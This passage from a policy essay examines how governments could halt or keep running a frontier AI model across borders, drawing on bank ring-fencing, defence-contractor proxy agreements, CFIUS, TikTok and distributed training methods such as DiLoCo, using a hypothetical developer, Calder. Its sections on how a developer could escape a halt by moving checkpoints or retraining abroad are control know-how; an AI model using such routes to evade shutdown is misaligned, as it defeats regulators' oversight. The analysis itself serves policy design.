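The 2001 Act would be a poor tool for halting an AI model because it lets ministers stop people from providing money or other economic benefits to someone, but not shut down a computer. If ministers thought that an American order to Calder Inc. would damage the British economy, they might be able to put pressure on the company by blocking British customers' payments to it, but that would not turn any model on or off.

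### The rules that followed

Regulators responded to the 2008 financial crisis partly by ring-fencing, which means keeping a group's local assets or operations under local control so the rest of the group cannot draw on them.

The US Federal Reserve adopted its main rule in 2014. A foreign bank with at least $50 billion of assets in American subsidiaries had to put nearly all of those subsidiaries under one American holding company by July 2016. The holding company must meet American requirements for capital (money that can absorb losses) and for ready cash. The bank's American branches can stay outside it.

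The European Union followed in 2019. A foreign group with €40 billion or more of assets in the EU, and at least two banks or investment firms there, must place them under a single EU parent. Groups had until the end of 2023 to comply. The EU allows a second parent if having only one would break the home country's rules on separating different kinds of business. None of the American halt bills includes a comparable way to avoid a conflict with another country's law.

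Governments also made large banks plan for their own failure. In one method, called single point of entry, the authorities take over only the top parent company and make its shareholders and bondholders bear the losses, while the subsidiaries stay open. The Hoover Institution's *Making Failure Feasible* lists the American version of this method and the EU's 2014 directive on failing banks among the main alternatives to bankruptcy and bailouts.

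Foreign regulators will cooperate with such a plan only if they believe that the parent will support their local subsidiary. International standards therefore require the biggest banks to place much of the subsidiary's loss-absorbing money there in advance. (Some governments go further and agree on separate local control of a sensitive business before any crisis.)

The plans are still largely untested. Switzerland had one for Credit Suisse, but when the bank ran into trouble in 2023, the government arranged a takeover by UBS instead.

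### Is ring-fencing a good idea?

The best argument for ring-fencing is that it lets a regulator know what a local company owns and who runs it, so the regulator can act without waiting for another government. Silicon Valley Bank's British arm became a separate subsidiary in 2022. When its American parent failed in March 2023, HSBC bought the subsidiary for £1 within three days. Separation did not make the bank safe, since customers had still rushed to withdraw their money, but it gave the Bank of England a whole company to sell.

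The argument against ring-fencing is that it traps resources. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of spare cash, divided equally among subsidiaries in five countries that don't let the cash leave. If one subsidiary needs $5 billion, it fails, even though the group has twice that amount. The Basel Committee warned that ring-fencing in one country could put more stress on the rest of a group and make further defaults more likely. Its members could not agree on whether the benefits of ring-fencing outweighed the drawbacks.

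The banking industry was less divided. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, called national ring-fencing "unnecessary and disproportionate" in *Making Resolution Robust* (2012). Banks had an obvious interest in opposing it, since they save money when they can move cash freely between countries.

Regulators may also race to freeze assets. If each expects the others to freeze, it does best to freeze the assets it controls first. A parent company that sees this coming will bring cash home early, which gives the regulators another reason to hurry. Rules made in advance reduce the incentive to race, because the money is already where each regulator wants it. This seems to me the strongest reason to prefer such rules to freezes like BaFin's.

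Governments can cooperate, though. In October 2008, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee the borrowing of Dexia, a troubled bank, and split the burden 60.5%, 36.5% and 3%, based roughly on who owned its shares. But Belgium and the Netherlands broke up another bank, Fortis, along national lines. Their supervisors had worked together for years and still disagreed about how bad its position was and how urgently they needed to act. Governments looking at the same AI test results could disagree in the same way.

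### What a severed AI lab would lose first

If a dispute cut Calder Research in London off from Calder Inc., its scientists would first lose their credentials, and with them access to the weights and the machines in Texas and Norway. Next they would lose the shared code, and any copies on their laptops would soon be out of date, as LBIE's records were. They would also lose the help of the American engineers who know why a training run keeps crashing. Meanwhile, competitors would be trying to hire the best people in London.

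LBIE could at least pay other firms for access to the systems it needed. Calder Research might not have that option, because a halt order or an export rule could forbid Calder Inc. from helping, even for a fee.

Model weights also differ from money because they can be copied. The $1 billion that BaFin froze was unavailable in London, but Norway could seize a copy of Calder's weights without depriving Texas of them. Governments would therefore have less reason to race for the weights than for the chips, which only one government can use at a time. But a government that expected Calder to delete or lock its local copy would still want to act early.

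Ring-fencing would fix most of these problems for a government that wants the work to continue, because Calder Research would already have what it needed. But an American halt order to Calder Inc. would then not stop the London work. A bank regulator usually wants a subsidiary cut off from its parent to keep operating, at least until it can close in an orderly way, while a government that thinks a model is dangerous wants the subsidiary to stop working on it.

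The worst outcome may be a subsidiary that can keep a model running but can't look after it. LBIE was left holding live trades that it could not manage. If Calder's Norwegian machines kept serving hospitals after the break, but the people who watched for misuse and fixed security flaws were all in Texas, the model would be less safe than before anyone tried to stop it. A Norwegian regulator would need to know beforehand which of those people it could replace, and shut the model down if it could replace none of them.

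## Can a local unit be placed under one government's control in advance?

A local unit can be placed under one government's control in advance if its foreign owner agrees, and owners usually agree only because they want something from the government. For decades the United States has let foreign companies own American defence contractors on condition that approved Americans run them. In January 2026 TikTok's American data and recommendation algorithm moved to a new company with a majority-American board. An AI developer's local unit would be harder to separate because it would need its own copy of the weights and the computers to run them, and other governments couldn't easily stop a copy that the local government can keep running.

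### Defence contractors with foreign owners

eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a federal rule, requires officials to treat an American company as ineligible for classified work if a foreign owner could use its position to reach classified information or disrupt the contract. The company remains ineligible until it has safeguards in place. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, negotiates most of these safeguards. Their strictness depends mainly on how much of the company the foreign owner controls.

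A security control agreement is meant for a foreign owner that has a seat on the board but does not control the company. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a Danish corporation with 25% of the votes. At least one director must be an outsider who is a US citizen with a security clearance.

A special security agreement is used when the owner controls the company. The owner keeps one or two board seats and a direct say in ordinary business, but American directors with security clearances outnumber its representatives. Before the company can see the most sensitive material, such as top secret information, officials may have to determine that its access would not harm national security.

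Under a proxy agreement, the owner gives its voting rights to American citizens whom DCSA has approved. Under a voting trust, the owner also transfers legal title to its shares. In both cases the company can compete for any classified contract, because the owner no longer runs it. The company must also be able to survive as a business without its owner, which Lehman's London company could not have done.

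### Inside a proxy board

Under the government's template, DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, the owner chooses at least three initial proxy holders. They must live in the United States and have no previous ties to the company or its owner. They all become directors and can appoint and remove the other directors.

After that, the owner loses most of its say. When a proxy holder leaves, the others nominate a replacement. The owner can veto a nominee without giving a reason. But if it vetoes three in a row, the third takes office with DCSA's approval, unless the owner has good grounds for an appeal. The owner can dismiss a proxy holder on its own authority only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

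Terms vary between companies. Leonardo DRS's *Amended and Restated Proxy Agreement* covers an American defence firm whose Italian parent was about 30% owned by the Italian government. It requires at least five proxy holders, and the parent's American holding company appoints both the first holders and their replacements.

Proxy holders must put the US national interest first, and those of the company and its shareholders second. An ordinary director of Calder Research owes no such duty to the British government. Proxy holders do negotiate their pay with the owner, so they are not fully independent of it. In 1996 GAO, Congress's audit agency, described them as representing the Defense Department's interests even though the owner selects them.

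The owner keeps control of a few major decisions. The proxy holders need its written approval to sell, merge or dissolve the business, file for bankruptcy, or mortgage the assets for most purposes. The owner can also demand these steps, and the proxy holders must then help carry them out in accordance with American law. A foreign government that wanted the work to stop could therefore press the owner to dissolve its American subsidiary. Dissolution would be slow, but an agreement for an AI unit should still guard against it, perhaps by requiring the host government's consent to any closure.

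The owner can receive financial information and send written questions about the accounts, and it receives any dividends. Most other contact needs permission. A proxy holder must approve business visits in advance. The company must have a plan covering email, telephone and video calls, with a diagram of the networks it shares with its owner. The company and its owner cannot share offices, and they need DCSA's approval to share employees. The owner normally meets the proxy holders once a year, and DCSA approves the agenda.

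If the company or its owner seriously breaches the agreement, the Pentagon can respond without taking over the business. It can revoke the company's security clearance or bar it from government contracts. It can also transfer the classified work to another qualified company at the first company's expense.

### CFIUS and its conditions

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for threats to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the Defense, Justice, Commerce and Homeland Security departments. The committee can clear a deal, clear it on conditions or refer it to the President, who can block it or order the investor to sell. The committee may impose conditions only if no other law deals adequately with the risk and officials can check that the company is complying.

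Many of these conditions, such as separate computer networks and government-approved directors, resemble parts of a proxy agreement. Others protect supply. In its report on 2025, CFIUS lists promises to keep supplying the US government for a set period, and rights for the government if the company decides to leave a line of business. These supply conditions are closer to what a host state would want from an AI developer whose model runs in its hospitals.

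The number of agreements makes supervision difficult. GAO found that it had grown roughly fourfold in a decade. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its members made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six agreements or conditions. The Trump administration wants to stop using open-ended agreements for investors from countries it considers adversaries, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026).

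Companies do break their promises. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed that T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, had paid a $60 million fine after failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to data. A rule published later that year (Federal Register, 2024) raised the maximum penalties. But a fine comes only after a breach, which could be too late if the model is dangerous.

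CFIUS can act only on foreign investments. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers attach conditions to takeovers, including those of AI companies. If Calder Inc. set up Calder Research itself, there was probably no takeover to review. Britain would need something else to bargain with, such as a large public contract or the electricity for a new data centre.

### TikTok: from Project Texas to the joint venture

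ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, spent years trying to satisfy CFIUS without selling the American business. Its plan, Project Texas, created a subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security to control access to American users' data. Oracle, an American software company, would host the data, inspect the source code and build the version of the app that Americans downloaded. CFIUS would approve the subsidiary's directors. TikTok estimated the cost at about $1.5 billion, and by 2024 it claimed to have spent more than $2 billion.

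The draft agreement that TikTok submitted in August 2022 had a shutdown clause under which the US government could suspend the app in the United States if TikTok broke certain terms. The clause is one of the closest precedents for a halt power that a company accepts in advance.

Officials rejected the plan anyway. When TikTok later went to court, the government argued that some American data would still reach China, that ByteDance's executives would keep their influence over the American business, and that the algorithm would still depend on code from China. Oracle estimated that reviewing TikTok's roughly two billion lines of code would take three years. Officials doubted that they could monitor all this, and they did not trust ByteDance to keep its word. A shutdown clause is of little use if the government cannot tell when the company has broken the terms.

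In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and a deal to put the business in a new joint venture closed a year later. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15% of the venture, ByteDance owns 19.9%, and affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors own 30.1% (Fortune, 2025). TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, and an Oracle executive both sit on its seven-member board (Canadian Lawyer, *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations*).

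The joint venture has possession of the algorithm for American users, but ByteDance reportedly still owns the underlying technology and licenses it to the venture. The venture retrains, tests and updates the algorithm, according to BGR's *TikTok In America Is Now US-Owned With Major Changes Coming*, and Oracle's American cloud protects it (Caixin Global, 2026). Zhang and Xing (2025) reported in *TikTok CEO Updates U.S. Operations, Announces New Data Security Joint Venture* that companies wholly owned by ByteDance also continue to run TikTok's commercial activities in the United States.

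Fortune (2026) wrote that the result looked a lot like what ByteDance had proposed years earlier. The engineering is similar, since Oracle still hosts the data and the venture still reviews the code, but the ownership has changed significantly. If Beijing now told ByteDance to withdraw, the Americans would have a working copy of the algorithm and the machines to run it. They would probably lose ByteDance's future improvements and might face a dispute over the licence.

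Code review would help even less with an AI model, because nobody can reliably work out what a model will do by reading its weights. Britain would have to test Calder's model instead, and test it again after each update.

### The golden share in US Steel

A golden share gives a government special rights in a company, usually vetoes, without making it a major investor. The CFIUS regulation *Control*, in the eCFR, lists "a special share" among the ways of controlling a company.

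When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $15 billion in June 2025, the US government received a golden share. The share allows the President to appoint one director and to veto decisions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad or closing certain plants early. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reportedly warned that President Trump would use his veto.

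A golden share that lets a government veto closure works well for a steel mill, because the company has to decide to close the mill and it stays in Illinois during the dispute. But Calder Inc. could end most of the work in London by revoking logins from Texas, without a vote by Calder Research's board. A British golden share would therefore have to cover withdrawing credentials and deleting weights as well as closing offices. It would help Britain keep work going, but it could not force the company to stop work. Ireland would have a further problem with a golden share in Calder Ireland, because the EU's top court has struck down several golden shares for restricting the free movement of capital.

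### What a British agreement with Calder would need

Suppose Britain offered Calder a contract to supply a model to British hospitals, and in return asked for an agreement over Calder Research. Britain might later want to stop the model, or to keep it running after the United States had ordered a halt. Some parts of the agreement would help more with one of these aims than with the other.

| Part | Would it help Britain stop work? | Would it help Britain keep work going? |
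|---|---|---|
| British-approved directors who control the votes | A little, since any directors must obey a British order | Yes, they could refuse the parent's instruction to stop |
| A copy of the weights in Britain | No, it adds a copy to stop | Yes, nothing runs without it |
| Computers in Britain | Yes, officials could reach them | Yes |
| Credentials under local control | Yes, if Texas cannot restart the machines | Yes, if Texas cannot lock them |
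| Engineers in London | Yes, they know what is running | Yes |
| A tested shutdown procedure | Yes | Only if the tests cover restarting and running without Texas |

The directors and engineers should be British residents and not American citizens, because Americans would find it hardest to ignore the prison terms in the FRONTIER Act.

**Weights.** Calder could encrypt the British copy and divide the key into parts, so that unlocking it takes the British regulator's part and one other, from either Calder Research or Calder Inc. The regulator and Calder Research could then start the model despite an American halt order, but nobody could start that copy if Britain ordered a halt. Since the weights stay readable in a computer's memory once loaded, the machines would also have to request the key again at short intervals, perhaps once a day, and shut down if it didn't arrive. However, a technical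 failure at the regulator could cut off the hospitals.

American export controls might prevent the copy from arriving, because Calder Inc. could need a licence to send it. Britain could rely on a model it had already received, but perhaps not on that model's successor.

If the London unit alone held the administrator accounts, the United States would lose its quickest way to stop the British copy of the model. One compromise would let Calder Inc. pause the machines remotely for 72 hours, without deleting anything, after which the London directors could restart them. This would allow an immediate stop in a real emergency and give the governments three days to talk. Britain would have to accept a short interruption, so the hospitals would need a way to manage without the model.

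A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk day and night takes at least five engineers, allowing for holidays. A local unit that monitored separately for misuse, intruders and hardware faults would need about 15 engineers for those jobs alone, and more to repair the model and test new versions.

Staff in London and Texas should also be freer to talk to each other than a proxy board and its foreign owner are. The Pentagon restricts contact between those two because it fears leaks to the owner. But if a London engineer finds a way around the model's safeguards, the engineers in Texas need to know at once. The agreement could bar Calder Inc. from giving instructions on certain subjects while letting safety reports pass in both directions.

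The regulator should rehearse a shutdown with real machines. It could issue a mock order at an inconvenient hour and time how long Calder Research takes to stop every machine, lock the backups and confirm what it has done. The hospitals would switch to their fallback, and the engineers would then restart the model from its saved weights. In a separate exercise, Calder would disconnect London from Texas for a week. If any system failed, Britain would learn what the unit still lacked while Texas could still help.

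### Is the separation worth its price?

StoneTurn, a consultancy, warns that separate offices, computer systems and staff can add significant costs. TikTok says it spent more than $2 billion on Project Texas, for an app that already existed. Running one finished model for hospitals might cost much less. Giving Calder Research the means to train its own frontier models would cost far more, because it would need thousands of specialised chips that the whole group could otherwise use.

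Each extra copy of the weights also gives thieves another target. Suppose each site has an independent 2% chance a year of having its weights stolen. If Britain, Ireland and Norway each demanded a copy alongside the one in Texas, the annual chance of at least one theft would rise from 2% to nearly 8%. The real risk could be higher, since small local teams may be worse at security than headquarters. Stopping the model everywhere would also require the cooperation of four governments.

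Britain could reduce these problems by setting different requirements for different models. For an older model that testers know well and hospitals rely on, it could reasonably ask for everything in the table. For Calder's newest and most dangerous model, it could do without a local copy and ask for a tested way to cut off British users and any British machines involved.

If Britain mainly wants its hospitals to keep working, it may do better to have them sign a standby contract with another developer and practise switching to its model, much as the Pentagon can move classified work to another contractor. That would be cheaper than duplicating part of an AI lab, and it would not spread Calder's weights. The standby developer should not be American, because a broad enough order from Washington could stop both models on the same day.

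## What does a halt in one country do to a training run spread over several?

A halt in one country usually delays such a run without ending it. Each site normally has a complete copy of the model, so the chips elsewhere can finish training it. Suppose Calder is training a model on 60,000 chips in Texas and 40,000 in Norway. If Norway orders a halt a third of the way through a 90-day run, the Texas chips finish the model 40 days late. The example is partly hypothetical, because no developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a frontier model from scratch across a national border.

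### Why the sites exchange updates

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. After each batch, the chips calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each weight so that the predictions improve slightly. They change the weights and move on to the next batch. Each round, called a step, may take one or several seconds.

Developers speed up training with data parallelism. They put a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips and give each group different text. At the end of every step, the groups average their gradients and apply the same update to their copies, which keeps the copies identical. No group can start the next step without the average, so one slow group delays all the others.

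Averaging is quick inside a data centre and slow between distant ones, mainly because so much data has to be sent. In an example from Wei (2026), sending a model's weights takes 1.3 seconds over a data centre's own links and 128 seconds over a long-distance connection of one gigabit per second. Distance adds a further delay, since light takes about 40 milliseconds to travel through 8,000 kilometres of optical fibre, roughly the distance from Texas to Norway.

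Calder could tolerate that delay once per step, but it could not sensibly split one copy of the model between the two countries, because the chips sharing a copy exchange partial results many times within a step. Microsoft keeps this kind of work inside a single site, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Each site therefore holds a complete copy of the model, and if one site stops, the others still have a copy to train.

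### Synchronising less often

Sites can exchange much less data if their copies are allowed to drift apart for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for H steps without contacting the others. The researchers mostly used 500 steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
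4. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the starting weights.
5. Every site receives the updated weights and begins again.

If k sites start from weights θ and site i has weights θᵢ after H steps, the average difference is Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ). The simplest update subtracts Δ from θ. If one weight starts at 1.00 and reaches 1.04 in Texas and 1.02 in Norway, Δ is −0.03 and the new value is 1.03. The researchers got better results by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one.

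With eight groups of chips, DiLoCo communicated 500 times less than data-parallel training and produced a slightly better model with the same amount of computing. But the tests covered only models of 60 million to 400 million weights, which are tiny by current standards.

DiLoCo still made every site wait for the slowest one at each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a method that removes the wait. The team divided the model into 24 pieces, and at each step the sites send one piece to a central synchroniser, a program that runs on ordinary processors. The synchroniser merges whatever has arrived, even from a single site, and gives missing sites a weight of zero. A run can therefore continue when a site drops out, whether from a power cut or a government order.

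*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) found that its method matched data-parallel training on models of up to nine billion weights. The largest model averaged 68.0 on text tests, against 67.8 for its data-parallel equivalent, and 55.3 against 56.2 on image tests. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that often failed, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could reconfigure itself around failures. The paper compares the 88% with 27%, which is the figure for data-parallel training without reconfiguration.

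The researchers also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran more than 20 times faster than data-parallel training over the same links. The researchers call this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a developer planning a large data-parallel run would buy faster links. They cite a study by Acker and colleagues, whose version of DiLoCo did worse than data-parallel training.

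A frontier model may have a trillion weights, far more than the models in these tests. The team estimated that with one-second steps, two data centres training a five-billion-weight model need 104 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 90% of the time with data-parallel training, and 1.7 with Decoupled DiLoCo. If the bandwidth needed grows in proportion to the model, a trillion weights would take about 21,000 gigabits per second with data-parallel training and 340 with DiLoCo. A modern transatlantic cable carries hundreds of thousands of gigabits per second, so Calder could easily rent enough capacity for DiLoCo, but data-parallel training would need a large and expensive share of a cable.

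### Has a frontier run crossed a border?

Google has trained its largest models across several data centres since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google used ordinary synchronous training for Gemini Ultra, over its own fast network. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, confirmed that there were multiple sites but would not say how many (DCD's *Training Gemini TPUs multiple data centers and risks of cosmic rays*). For Gemini 2.5, Google linked several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and Google attributes the rest to recovering from failures, not to distance (*Gemini 2.5* (2025)). *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a figure of 97% for Gemini 1.0, which was trained at a smaller scale.

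OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5 because no single one had enough computing power, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). An OpenAI paper mentions jobs that span "multiple datacenters in the same grid" (cited in Lockwood, *multicluster training*), which suggests neighbouring sites more than sites on different continents.

Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart (GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*). One of its managers described the linked sites as "a network of sites supporting that one job" (Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*). Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* reports that the company is building data centres to the same design in Europe, including one at Loughton in England. The shared design would make it easier for the British and American sites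 to train one model together, though it does not mean they will.

Smaller public projects have gone further. Contributors around the world lent chips to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights (*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024)). Its 32-billion-weight successor used a global network that anyone could join (*INTELLECT-2* (2025)). The Google team also cites Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion weights, trained over the internet.

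INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, which is better suited to distant sites than pre-training, the long first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and a training cluster adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. Many sites can generate attempts without waiting for one another. They need updated weights regularly, but Wei estimates that only about 1% of the weights change in a step, so the training cluster can send just the changes.

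The closest case to a frontier run across borders is Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, which claims frontier-level scores on public coding tests (*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026)). Fireworks' *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* quotes Federico Cassano of Cursor as writing that the reinforcement learning was "distributed across 3 (sometimes 4) different clusters around the world". Fireworks sells computing services and worked on the run, so it has an interest in promoting the method, but Cursor also describes a pipeline "spanning multiple regions". Neither company names the countries in these statements.

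Reinforcement learning for a model close to the frontier has probably been spread across more than one country. For pre-training, there is public evidence of this only for much smaller models. However, developers rarely disclose where their chips are, and a company could have pre-trained a larger model across borders without telling anyone.

### Calder loses a site

Suppose Calder is pre-training a model on all 100,000 chips in a run planned to take 90 days. The run needs 100,000 × 90 = 9 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. By day 30 the chips have done 3 million, leaving 6 million.

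If Norway then halts the machines on its territory, the 60,000 chips in Texas need another 100 days and finish on day 130. If the United States halts only the Texas machines, the 40,000 in Norway need another 150 days and finish on day 180. (An American order to Calder Inc. itself could stop both sites, since its staff control the Norwegian machines remotely.)

In general, if a run planned for T days loses n of its N chips on day h, the delay is (T − h) × n ÷ (N − n) days. A temporary halt causes a shorter delay because the run can use all N chips again once the halt ends.

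| What happens | Run finishes on day |
|---|---|
| No halt | 90 |
| Norway halts on day 30 | 130 |
| Texas halts on day 30 | 180 |
| Norway halts on day 30 and lifts the order after 30 days | 102 |
| Texas halts on day 30 and restarts after 45 days | 117 |
| Norway halts on day 30 and Calder rents 40,000 chips elsewhere 20 days later | 98 |
| Norway halts on day 80 | 97 |
| Texas halts on day 80 | 105 |

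A government that wants to delay a model therefore has to act early. A Norwegian halt on day 80 would delay Calder's run by only a week, even though it would remove two-fifths of the chips. If Calder could replace that many chips at short notice, an early order would also cause much less delay. Calder might still owe rent on the idle Norwegian chips, depending on its lease.

These figures assume that every chip is equally fast, that linking the two sites and restarting add no delay, and that the model learns equally well from the same amount of computing on fewer chips. They also assume that each site has the data, code and staff it needs to keep training.

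The speed of the chips matters most. If the Norwegian chips were twice as fast as those in Texas, a Norwegian halt on day 30 would delay the end of the run to day 170, while a Texas halt would delay it only to day 135. A regulator that only counted chips would wrongly expect the Texas halt to cause the longer delay, because Texas has more of them.

Losses from linking the sites, by contrast, shorten the delay. If the connection wasted 10% of all the chips' time, the work planned for 90 days would be only 8.1 million chip-days. After a Norwegian halt, Texas would run alone without that waste and finish on day 120, ten days sooner than in the table.

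Restarting without the Norwegian chips would probably delay Calder by hours rather than weeks. In ordinary data-parallel training, the Texas chips would stop at the next step because the Norwegian gradients would never arrive, and engineers would have to restart the run in Texas alone. Google automated recovery from smaller losses of chips for Gemini 2.5. When a block of chips fails, the system continues with the remaining blocks after tens of seconds. Previously, it waited ten minutes or more for replacements. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the Texas chips would not have to stop at all, provided that the synchroniser was not in Norway.

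Google's experiments also give some support to the assumption about learning. Google trained a two-billion-weight model on four groups of chips, repeatedly adding up to twelve more groups for short periods and then removing them. The finished models scored about as well as those trained without the extra chips. The largest drop, from sixteen groups to four, removed 75% of the chips, a larger share than Calder would lose in either country.

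A run that uses reinforcement learning could be more vulnerable to a halt. If Calder's Norwegian site only generates attempts, halting it slows the run. But if the cluster that adjusts the weights is in Texas, a halt there stops the learning immediately, however many chips Calder has in Norway. Calder would have to set up a new training cluster in Norway before it could continue.

### What survives in the checkpoints

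A halt order stops the chips in one country, but the results of their work are stored in the model's weights, and other sites have copies. In synchronous training, the Texas copy matches the Norwegian one, so Calder loses almost nothing if Norwegian police lock the building without warning. With DiLoCo, it loses the training done on the Norwegian chips since the last exchange. If the sites exchange updates every 500 steps and each step takes one second, that is about eight minutes of work.

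To resume properly, Calder also needs the optimiser state, a set of running records that the training program keeps for each weight. The weights and optimiser state together are about three times the size of the weights alone. For a trillion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight, that is six terabytes, which takes 80 minutes to send at ten gigabits per second. A speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer said that a compressed checkpoint of a model on the scale of Kimi, a large Chinese model, is about 500 gigabytes and could take from several minutes to hours to copy. A developer that expected a halt could move everything it needed in an evening.

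Decoupled DiLoCo makes such preparations almost unnecessary. Every site regularly saves its own state, and if a site is missing, the synchroniser leaves it out of the checkpoint. When the missing site returns, it copies the weights and optimiser state from a working site and collects the updates it missed. If Norway lifted its order after a month, its chips could rejoin the run without stopping those in Texas, as long as American export rules allowed the copy to be sent.

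Export rules could also split the run without halting any chips. If Calder could not get a licence to send weights to Norway, the exchanges would have to stop, but the Norwegian chips could continue from the copy they already had. If this happened on day 30, Calder would end up with two models, one finished in Texas on day 130 and the other in Norway on day 180.

The unfinished model may also be useful or dangerous. By day 30 Calder's model has had a third of its planned computing, and Calder could give it some further training and use it. INTELLECT-1's developers published their intermediate checkpoints, so a government that halted a similar project could not prevent someone else from continuing the training.

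### What an order must cover to end the run

To end Calder's run, an order, or several governments' orders together, would have to cover:

1. The chips at every site, and any that Calder could rent afterwards.
2. The synchroniser and the storage that passes updates between sites. These use ordinary servers, so an order that mentioned only AI chips would miss them.
3. Every checkpoint, including the optimiser state, wherever Calder keeps it.
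4. Transfers of checkpoints or weights to another site, subsidiary or company.
5. Resuming the run under another name, including further training of the unfinished model.
6. Starting the same model again from scratch.

A developer that loses its checkpoints can still produce its model if it has chips free to train in another country. Suppose Norway halted Calder's machines there on day 30 and Calder also lost access to every checkpoint, but its Texas chips remained free to train. Calder could start again and do all 9 million chip-days in Texas, which would take 150 days and end on day 180. That is 50 days later than if it had lost only the Norwegian machines.

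Norway could forbid Calder to send a checkpoint out of the country. But once there is a copy in Texas, Norway can't do more than delay the model unless it has American help.

The authorities ordering a halt may not know that the run extends to other countries. Microsoft's linked sites depend on a dedicated long-distance network, which is hard to build unnoticed, but Google's 12-billion-weight run used connection speeds that data centres often already have. A Norwegian inspector who found 40,000 busy chips might see no sign that another 60,000 in Texas were training the same model. The order would have to require Calder to disclose the other sites in the run, and Norway would need a way to check the answer.

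## Who pays when a halt stops a cross-border compute contract?

The developer usually pays. Under English law, which many international contracts use, a foreign halt order excuses a party mainly when it makes that party's obligation illegal in the place where it must be carried out. If Norway closed a data centre, the owner would not have to supply chips there, and the developer would probably owe no rent. But if the United States ordered the developer to stop, the developer would probably owe rent for chips it could not use. The companies can agree on a different split, but they need to do so before anyone orders a halt.

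Suppose Calder Inc. leases its 40,000 Norwegian chips from a Norwegian company for three years at an invented price of $2.50 per chip per hour, and must pay whether or not it uses them. The rent is $100,000 an hour, or $216 million over a 90-day halt. English law governs the lease, London courts hear any dispute, and Calder pays the rent into a bank account in Oslo.

The owner has promised to keep the chips available, and Calder has promised to pay rent. A halt order might stop the owner from keeping its promise, but it would rarely forbid Calder from paying.

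### Illegal in which country?

The English rule comes from a dispute over shipping charges. In July 1918 Ralli Brothers, an English firm, chartered a Spanish steamship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona for £50 a ton. It owed half the freight in London when the ship sailed and half in Barcelona. Spain then capped freight on imported jute at 875 pesetas a ton, which was far below the agreed price by the time the ship arrived. The Spanish shipowners sued in England for the difference.

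In *Ralli Bros v Compania Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), the Court of Appeal held that the charterers did not have to make a payment in Spain that Spanish law forbade. The shipowners lost even though English law governed the contract and did not limit the price. Lord Justice Scrutton thought the parties must have meant "I will do it provided I can legally do so". The ruling excused only the amount above the Spanish legal limit, and nobody disputed the half already paid in London.

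A foreign order has much less effect if the contract can be performed somewhere else. In January 1986 President Reagan froze the Libyan government's property, including money in American banks' overseas branches. Bankers Trust of New York then refused to pay almost $300 million that a Libyan state bank claimed from its London branch, although Britain had not frozen the money.

In *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v Bankers Trust* (1989), Bankers Trust argued that it could transfer such a large dollar sum only through New York, where the payment was illegal. The judge held that the Libyan bank could demand cash in London. *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts*, an article in a commercial law journal, calls the banknote "the key to the success" of the claim. Bankers Trust, an American company, had to make a payment that the US president had forbidden, because English law governed the account and it could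 pay in London.

Calder would have the same difficulty with an American halt. Its engineers may need to log in from Texas to use the Norwegian chips, and the order would stop them. But according to New Law Journal's *Procedure* (2013), a summary of *Deutsche Bank v Unitech*, English law does not excuse a party because a preparatory step is illegal in another country. Calder's only duty is to pay in Oslo, which Norway has not banned.

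Whether a court or a ministry issues the order also matters. In *Litasco v Banque El Amana* (2025), the High Court held that the *Ralli* rule does not cover foreign court orders, which have their own rules on recognition (Norton Rose Fulbright's *Limitations to Ralli Bros rule on illegality at place of performance* (2025)). The owner of a Norwegian data centre might therefore have a weaker excuse if a judge closed it than if a ministry did, even though the computing would stop either way. The lease can prevent this difference by covering both kinds of order.

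### Can public policy excuse more?

English judges have recently suggested a wider excuse for not paying. EuroChem, a Russian fertiliser group, and its Swiss parent sued Société Générale and ING for €212 million on bonds that guaranteed a construction project in Russia. The banks said that EU sanctions forbade them to pay. The Commercial Court ruled for the banks in 2025. It held that the bonds required payment in France and Italy, where paying was illegal.

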